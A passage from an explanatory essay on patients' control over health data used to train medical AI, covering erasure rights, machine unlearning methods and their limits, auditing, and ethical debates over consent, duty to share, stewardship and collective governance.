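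Even when a patient has a ground for erasure, researchers can refuse if erasure would probably make their study impossible or "seriously impair" it. This defence is stronger when more people have asked. Removing one record from 57 million can't seriously impair a study, though removing one of the 20 known patients with a rare disease might. Researchers can also argue that nobody could check their published results if the data kept changing, but a locked archive copy would mostly solve that problem.

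The right covers only personal data, so it may not apply to a trained model. If the model counts as anonymous, Joan has no claim over it, even if a company trained it on her record. If someone can extract her details from it, the developer may have to remove them. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 accepts that a regulator can order a developer to delete a model trained unlawfully.

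In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to destroy health data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms built with that data. The order settled a case over Kurbo, the company's weight-loss app for children. But deleting a whole model is a penalty for a developer's wrongdoing, and it would be a strange response to a single patient who lawfully took part and then changed her mind.

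### Why the model doesn't change when the record goes

A hospital can easily remove one patient's data from a simple statistic such as an average. If three patients stayed in hospital for 4, 5 and 12 days, the average stay is 7 days. When the third patient withdraws, the hospital multiplies 7 by 3, subtracts 12 and divides by 2. The result is 4.5 days, the same as if that patient had never been counted.

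A health record model has no comparable part to subtract. During training, Joan's record slightly changed millions of the model's numbers. Each later patient's record changed those numbers further, so by the end her influence was mixed with everyone else's. The training program doesn't read the records again once it has finished, so deleting her file then doesn't change the model.

Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence on a trained model, not everything the model can infer about the patient. If Joan's record raised the model's estimate of her probability of alcohol dependence from 5% to 30%, successful unlearning brings it back to 5%. If the estimate falls to 0.1%, unlearning has damaged the model, and an attacker might infer from the unnaturally low figure that someone had removed a record with that diagnosis.

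### Training again, in whole or in part

The only certain way to remove a patient's record is to retrain the model from scratch without it. ZME Science reported that nobody can remove a person's record from a model like Foresight once it is trained. That is true of the existing model, but the team could replace it with a retrained one. Ellershaw and colleagues trained Foresight in four days on eight Nvidia A10 chips, or 768 chip-hours. At one or two dollars an hour, that is about $800 to $1,500. If NHS England wanted to honour every opt-out, the team could retrain the model each month, and the cost would be very small for a national project.

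Retraining gets harder as models grow. If training takes weeks on thousands of chips, a developer can't repeat it each time a patient withdraws. Retraining also requires developers to keep the training records, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to delete them when the project ends. A hospital that has approved a model for use in care would need to test each new version, since a retrained model can make slightly different errors.

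Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed training a model in separate parts. The developer divides the patients into, for example, 20 groups, trains a separate model on each group and averages the predictions. If a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for that patient's group, which takes about a twentieth of the work. The developer can reduce the work further by training on each group's records in stages, saving a copy of the model after each stage, and restarting from the last copy made before the patient's record was used.

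This works best when few people leave. If k people withdraw at once and each was assigned to a group at random, the expected number of models to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95^k). That is 1 model for one person, about 8 for ten, and practically all 20 for the 158 people who left UK Biobank, in which case the developer would avoid almost no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 and 2.45 times on two fairly simple datasets, but only 1.36 times on a large collection of photographs.

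Splitting the patients among 20 models also makes the results less accurate for people with rare diseases. If 100 people in the data have a rare disease, each model trains on only about five of them, and averaging the 20 models doesn't match the accuracy of one model trained on all 100.

### Approximate forgetting

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead of replacing it. One method changes the model's numbers so that it assigns a lower probability to Joan's real history, the reverse of what training on her record did. The developer then trains the model briefly on other patients' records to repair the damage. Another method estimates how much her record shifted each number and reverses that shift.

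Researchers define successful unlearning with the formula for differential privacy, used here to compare a model after unlearning with one retrained without the record. If ε and δ are both 0, no test can distinguish the two models. Mathematicians can prove such a guarantee for some simple models, but developers of the large networks used on scans, notes and medical histories mostly have to rely on experiments.

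Experiments on medical models have had mixed results. *Forget-MI* (2025) tested a method for removing patients' data from models that read chest X-rays together with their written reports. The method cut the score of a membership inference attack on the removed patients by 0.202, and the model still performed as well on new patients as a fully retrained one. The model also became less accurate on the removed patients, with AUROC falling by 0.221. That drop is a good sign only to the extent that it brings accuracy on those patants closer to the retrained model's, because a model that no longer retains a patient's data should perform on that patient as it would on a new one.

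*MedForget* (2025) was a harder test. It arranged hospital data in nested levels, from institution to patient, examination and report section, and tried four methods of making models that handle both images and text forget material at each level. None removed everything it should have without making the model worse at diagnosis. When a method had removed only small items, prompts that added more and more surrounding context could often recover them. This is worrying for a patient like Joan, who might want one diagnosis forgotten but not her whole record.

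Li and colleagues found that training a medical language model on something else isn't enough to make it forget either. Forgotten material can also return by accident. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested general language models using unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. An average of 21% of the material remained after unlearning, and this rose to 83% when they compressed the models by storing each number in four bits, a routine way to save memory. The methods had changed the numbers so little that rounding undid the changes. A hospital that compresses a model to run it on its own computers could restore forgotten material without knowing.

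### How would Joan know?

An auditor can compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch, but a developer able to retrain would just use the retrained model. The comparison is still useful for choosing an unlearning method on a small model before applying it to a large one.

A less demanding check is to run a membership inference attack on the records of patients who have withdrawn. If the influence of their data has been removed from the model, the attack should do no better on them than on patients whose records were never used. The auditor should check this for unusual patients as well as on average.

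Random labels planted before training make a clearer test, but only for large groups. In Stibbe and colleagues' model, the labels scored only about 0.05 above guessing. If 158 patients left, half with each label, chance alone would typically move the score by about 0.05 in either direction, as much as the effect the auditor is looking for. About 2,000 patients would be enough for a clear result. When records are memorised this weakly, the test can't show whether a single patient's record has gone.

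The developer's records may therefore be better evidence than anything an auditor can measure in the model. A secure environment can log which patients' codes went into each training run and keep a fingerprint of the resulting file. If the environment's staff run the training themselves, they can certify that version 7 was trained after Joan's code was removed. Joan would have to trust the staff, as she already does with her record.

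Unlearning can create new risks. Anyone who has both the old and new versions of a model can compare them, and the places where they differ most may point to the person who withdrew, just as the difference between two counts exposed Joan to her neighbour. Handling hundreds of withdrawals in each update makes this harder. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that when they removed the records most exposed to membership inference and retrained the model, other records that had seemed safe became exposed. If the patients with the most unusual histories withdraw, those with the next most unusual histories may become more exposed.

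All these methods also require the developer to control every copy of the model. Once others have downloaded it, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make them install it. Foresight has never left NHS England's environment, so if its developers or a regulator decided that some patients' records should not have been used, staff could delete the only copy and train another without those records.

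## How much control should patients have?

Some ethicists think patients should decide who uses their records, while others think patients have a duty to share them. Still others would ban the sale of records or have patients decide as a group. In studies of public opinion, people mostly accept sharing if they trust the recipient and expect patients to benefit. A right to refuse has hindered research fairly little so far, because few people use it. Requiring every patient's consent can hinder research far more, because most people may never reply.

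### A company asks for a million scans

Suppose a company asks a hospital for a million de-identified chest scans, each from a different patient, to train a cancer detector that the company will sell. One of the scans is an X-ray that Joan Pickett had in 2021. The hospital took the scans to treat the patients, and nobody asked them whether a company could use the images. The detector might save lives by finding tumours early, and it might also make the company's owners rich.

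### Let each patient decide

Supporters of individual control argue that Joan gave the hospital information in trust during a consultation, for her treatment, so she should decide whether anyone uses it for something else. The campaign group Privacy International says in *Patient data and the healthcare AI boom* that organisations should always have patients' "fully informed consent" to process health data.

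*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) adds that nobody else can weigh the matter for Joan. An ethics committee can estimate the risk of a leak, but it can't know how much she minds a company profiting from her illness. Research can also do harm without any leak. Ploug cites a study which found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 a year more than the average person, a finding that could feed prejudice against obese people.

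Ploug also cites surveys in which 12% to 15% of patients had kept information from health staff because they worried about privacy. Those worries were about health records in general, so the surveys don't show that the use of data for research makes patients withhold information.

The obesity example exposes a weakness in the argument. If one obese patient withholds her record, the study goes ahead with everyone else's and reaches the same result. Ploug replies that patients can also press researchers to redesign a project, start a public debate and encourage others to refuse. They can, but those are ways of acting together, which a consent form doesn't provide.

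The practical objection is that patients would have to make too many decisions. Lutz de Araujo and colleagues, some of whom have a stake in an imaging-data company, argue that individual control burdens people with protecting their own data and could deprive the public of the benefits of large datasets. Ploug's answer is "meta consent", in which patients choose how researchers ask for their consent. Joan could agree in advance to all university research on cancer but ask to decide separately about each company. This would greatly reduce the number of questions but, like dynamic consent, it doesn't settle what to do about patients who never reply.

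### A duty to help

The philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that you should wade in, even though you will get muddy. In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) apply this "duty of easy rescue" to medical records. Under this duty, you ought to do something if it burdens you little and benefits others greatly. The duty also applies when many people each bear a small burden, as they would if everyone could help end a blood shortage by posting a few millilitres of blood.

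They argue that most research on records does patients almost no harm. They estimate from American reports of large breaches that healthcare providers lose or expose the records of about 0.02% of the population each year. By comparison, road accidents injure about 0.7% each year. Research accounts for only some of those breaches, and many of the breaches do no harm.

The estimate leaves out breaches at outside companies that manage records, because those companies don't do medical research. Including them raises the figure about 15-fold, to about 0.33%. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that those records would have leaked whether or not anyone used them for research. But AI developers often rely on outside companies for storage and computing, so a risk estimate for the scans should account for breaches at such companies.

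Their proposal has more safeguards than the pond example suggests. Under it, a project must be likely to have significant value for health and must need the data. If the risk is more than minimal, researchers should first try to reduce it, for example by working in a secure facility. If they can't, they should ask for consent where practicable, and otherwise go ahead only if the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm.

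Ploug objects that research is not much like a rescue. The child will drown unless someone acts, whereas a study may find nothing, or lead to a treatment that few people can afford. Someone who wants to prevent harm could do so more reliably by giving blood. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* (2022) also describes the duty to rescue more narrowly, as applying when only immediate action can prevent serious harm. Sharing an archive of old scans does not seem to meet that condition.

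Porsdam Mann and colleagues partly anticipated this. People who sign an organ donor card don't know whether anyone will ever need their organs, but signing is still good because it burdens them so little. The comparison supports a moral duty to share health data, and the case for that duty is stronger for a cancer detector than for most research. The comparison gives less support for using Joan's scan against her wishes, because even countries that presume consent to organ donation let people refuse.

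They reply that societies do impose some burdens for the common good, such as taxes and jury service. Ploug thinks data differs from money because it is personal and contributes directly to a particular product. A taxpayer has little connection with any one thing the government buys, but Joan's scan would help build this company's detector.

### Nobody owns the scans

David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford University, and four colleagues argue that nobody owns medical data, neither patients nor hospitals. *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020), a press release from RSNA, a society of radiologists, summarises their proposal. Under the proposal, once a scan has been used for the patient's care, everyone who holds it becomes a steward, with a duty to protect the patient's privacy and to let others use the scan to help future patients. Researchers may use the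 data to study how disease works, but not to examine the person it came from.

A steward, such as a hospital, can charge a reasonable fee for preparing the data, but it can't sell the data for profit or give one company access while shutting out its competitors. A company can profit from the work it does, such as building a detector, but not from the data itself. The hospital doesn't have to ask patients for consent, and patients may not be able to opt out. Larson argues in *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (Borfitz, 2020) that people have benefited from medical research for centuries and so shouldn't be able to withhold data that would help others.

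Megan Doerr of Sage Bionetworks, an open-science organisation, welcomed the proposal but told Borfitz, "We can’t promise anybody that their privacy is going to be protected." This is a serious problem because Larson's team denies patients an opt-out on the condition that their privacy is protected. Larson would share data only with people who identify themselves, and would penalise anyone who misuses it. UK Biobank also vetted researchers and held them to contracts, but its data still ended up for sale. Larson's safeguards are more convincing if the scans never leave a system that the hospital controls.

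The ban on sales would also be hard to enforce. The framework lets a company that receives data fund the hospital's research, provided it isn't paying for the data. If a company gave the hospital £10 million for a "research partnership" and received a million scans the same month, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the money was for the research or the scans.

### Deciding together

Joan has almost no bargaining power, because losing one scan in a million would hardly affect the company. A body that represents all the patients could withhold every scan until the company accepted its terms. Such a body could be a patient panel that votes on requests, a data trust whose trustees must act in patients' interests, or a cooperative whose members set the rules. It could also consider harms to a whole group, such as the prejudice that worries Ploug.

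For *Comfort, trust and benefit* (2026), Plage, Duong and colleagues held workshops in Queensland, Australia, where people imagined being patients at a hospital that was training AI on its records. Participants rated their trust and the benefit they expected on a scale from 0 to 7, then discussed what would make them more comfortable. They accepted that AI needs data from many people, but expected a say in the rules in return. Plage and colleagues conclude that communities should help decide which AI projects come first and who benefits.

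That goes further than the usual consultation. For example, NHS Cheshire and Merseyside and its partners, including a civic data cooperative, held six focus groups with 46 residents about a planned secure data environment. Residents could comment on the policies but couldn't veto a project.

A panel can also overrule people. If most of its members have had cancer, they may approve a detector that Joan doesn't want to contribute to. An opt-out for those who disagree would deal with this, and the panel would still have a large set of scans to bargain with. A hospital that picks the members can also choose people likely to agree with it, much as UK Biobank's review of its own leak relied on people who had served on its committees. Selecting members at random would help with this.

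Letting participants set the terms of access to their data doesn't seem to make many more people join a study. *Young people's data governance preferences for their mental health data* reports an experiment in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some young people were invited to a study in which researchers set the terms, and others to one in which participants would set them democratically. Enrolment did not differ significantly. But the main argument for a vote is that it is fair, which doesn't depend on whether it increases enrolment.

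*Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* (2026) proposes a public utility for scans like those in the example. In one version, a US state would set up a corporation and require clinics to give it access to their lung-screening images, which would stay where they are. This public ownership wouldn't give patients a vote unless the law also put them on the corporation's board.

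### What the company would get

| Position | Could the company use the scans? | On what terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual control | Only the scans of patients who agree | The hospital explains the company's role, and patients can refuse companies but accept universities |
| Duty to contribute | Yes, without consent, if the risk is minimal and the detector is likely to improve health | Strong security, and compensation for anyone harmed by a leak |
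| Stewardship | Yes, without consent and perhaps without an opt-out | No sale and no exclusive deal; other qualified developers can have the scans too |
| Collective control | Yes, if the patients' body agrees | Whatever it negotiates on uses, prices and benefits |

Changing how the company gets access could narrow the disagreement. For a competition on detecting breast cancer, developers sent their models to Sage Bionetworks, whose staff ran them on hundreds of thousands of mammograms. This let the developers fit their models to the images without seeing them. Doing the same would reduce the risk that most concerns people who hold the second and third positions, though the hospital would still need to test the finished model for memorised scans.

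This would not satisfy a patient who objects to the company itself. Leaving out Joan's scan would make no noticeable difference to the detector, so if she refuses, it is hard to see why the hospital should override her. Defenders of a duty to share data could reply that the same is true of every patient. So whether the hospital can respect refusals without making the detector noticeably worse depends on how many patients refuse and which ones.

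### What people say they want

For *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, Kuo, O’Hanlon and colleagues (2026) held eight online focus groups with 41 British adults between May and July 2024. Each group discussed three scenarios: a university's request for limited data for a cancer project, a request for much more data for a general research database, and a project that involved a child's data, a company and transfers abroad.

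People were most comfortable with the first scenario and most cautious about the third. Because the third combined a child, a company and foreign transfers, the comparison doesn't show how much of the caution was about the company. In discussion, participants said they trusted universities more than companies, which many suspected of hidden motives. Many still accepted companies under certain conditions. One said, "I don’t have concerns about companies making money as long as patients benefit."

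Participants also wanted to know what each study was for, to have time to think before agreeing, and to be able to leave later. Some wanted to agree to certain uses and refuse others, as meta consent would allow. According to NDORMS, the Oxford department behind the study, one woman said that as a person she had many reservations about sharing her data, especially with companies, but that as a patient she would share it with almost anyone who could speed up treatment for her long-term condition.

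A sample of 41 people can show what reasons the public has for its views, but not how common each view is. Thirty of them had a chronic illness and 25 had a degree. Many had also joined a register of people willing to hear about research, so they were probably more favourable to research than most people.

Surveys cover more people, but their questions are often vaguer. *Trust and trade* (2026) cites figures from 2024 in which 72% to 83% of people trusted the NHS to keep data secure, and says that trust in drug and technology companies is much lower. Healthcare Management reports that most people polled by the Health Foundation, a British charity, were open to sharing data to develop AI systems in the NHS. Pharmacy Business adds that support differed significantly between socioeconomic groups. People who approve of AI for the NHS may not approve of a company training a detector on NHS scans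 and selling it around the world.

People's answers also depend on what they know. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review which found that people generally want researchers to ask for consent, but become more favourable when someone explains what the research is for. Both defenders of consent and defenders of a duty to share data can cite this review.

### Refusing and never replying

Few people opt out of sharing their health data when sharing is the default. Even after the rush of objections in June 2021, only 4.97% of people in England had opted out, according to *NHS national data opt-outs*. The share was 5.53% among women and 4.41% among men. Among people in their forties, it had more than doubled, to 6.04%.

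Refusal can be much more common locally. According to *National data opt out programme*, the average opt-out rate in December 2018 was 2.8%, but one area had reached 10.1%, and in some GP practices every patient had opted out. Those patients probably did not all make the choice themselves.

If researchers need each person's consent, the share who agree depends heavily on how they ask. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (2023) reviewed 15 studies that reused health records. On average, 84% of people agreed in the studies that asked them to opt in, compared with 96.8% in the one study that relied only on an opt-out. But *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system* (2025) describes an American project that contacted 231,099 adults and got consent from only 9,286, or 4%. The project asked people to join a continuing study, which is a bigger request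 than permission to reuse an old scan.

The people who agreed differed from those who did not. Of those who agreed, 71% were female, compared with 54% of the others, and a smaller proportion were poor. About 4.4% of non-Hispanic white people agreed, compared with about 2.4% of everyone else. *Which demographic characteristics are associated with willingness to take part* (2025) found that older people, people with more education and those with several long-term illnesses were more willing to share their data. It cites American research in which 70% of white participants and 56% of Black participants were willing to take part in research.

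The table below shows what such rates could mean for the million scans, assuming that 1 scan in 200 shows cancer and that 17.6% of the patients belong to minority groups, as in the American project. The middle two rows also assume that all groups refuse at the same rate.

| How the hospital decides | Scans | Cancers in minority patients |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every scan | 1,000,000 | 880 |
| Opt-out, and 5% refuse | 950,000 | about 840 |
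| Asks for a yes, and 84% agree | 840,000 | about 740 |
| Asks for a yes, and 4% agree, at the American project's unequal rates | 40,000 | about 21 |

The last row would be very bad for minority patients because it includes only 21 of their cancers. Even if the company used all 21 to test the detector and it found 18, its true success rate in these patients could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 97%. With 880 cancers, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Borfitz quotes Doerr as saying that opt-outs would make biased data even more biased. That is a good reason not to rely on a posted consent form, but a weak reason to abolish an opt-out that 5% of people use, unless refusals are concentrated in one group.

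Ploug is right that differences between people who agree to share their data and people who refuse don't always distort a result. If tumours look much the same in both groups, a tumour detector may work equally well for both. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that nobody can measure the distortion properly, because researchers don't see the data of people who refuse. But the smaller the share of people missing, the smaller the distortion is likely to be. If 5% are missing and a disease is twice as common among them, researchers will underestimate how common it is by about 5%. If 96% are missing, with the same difference in disease rates, their estimate will be about half the true figure.

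Statistical corrections are also hard to transfer from one project to another. Women were more likely than men to opt out in England, but more likely to agree in the American project. None of these studies trained a medical model with and without the people who refused, so the effect of refusals on a real detector is unknown.

Using every scan wouldn't make the data representative either, because people who can't get to a hospital have no scans in its archive. Dropping consent at a rich hospital does nothing for patients in places with few scanners, which matters for Seastedt and colleagues' argument that restricting data leaves AI dependent on the same few populations.

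### Gifts, sales and shares

Many people share their data to help others. One of Kuo and colleagues' participants said, "I wouldn’t be here now but for people consenting." In 1970, the sociologist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would discourage people from giving it, and some people have a similar worry about data. Payment could turn a gift into a sale, pressure people who need the money, and make those who gave freely feel foolish.

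But the scans are already going to a company. If it sells the detector, refusing to pay patients only affects who receives the money. Inoue warns that participants may see an imbalance between what they contribute and who benefits, which can weaken the trust that data projects depend on.

Paying each patient would achieve little. If the company paid £5 million for the million scans, each person would get £5, and finding all the patients might cost more than the payments. The same sum could buy the hospital several scanners. But a hospital that earns money from each deal has a reason to approve weak projects, which is partly why Larson's team would forbid sales.

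Even a free licence to use the detector could count as payment under Larson's framework. An American judge took the same view of the licence that Google gave the University of Chicago. The hospital could instead set conditions that benefit patients everywhere, such as a cap on the price for public hospitals or a requirement to publish how well the detector works for each ethnic group. Plage and colleagues suggest that any time AI saves should go back into human care. A patients' panel would be well placed to choose between such terms, because its members wouldn't profit from the deal.

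Compensating patients for harm is different from buying their data, so the data would still be a gift. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a public fund for people harmed by a leak. Claimants wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they would have to prove that the leak caused the harm. That could be very hard for someone like Joan, who might lose a job without ever learning that the employer had seen her record.
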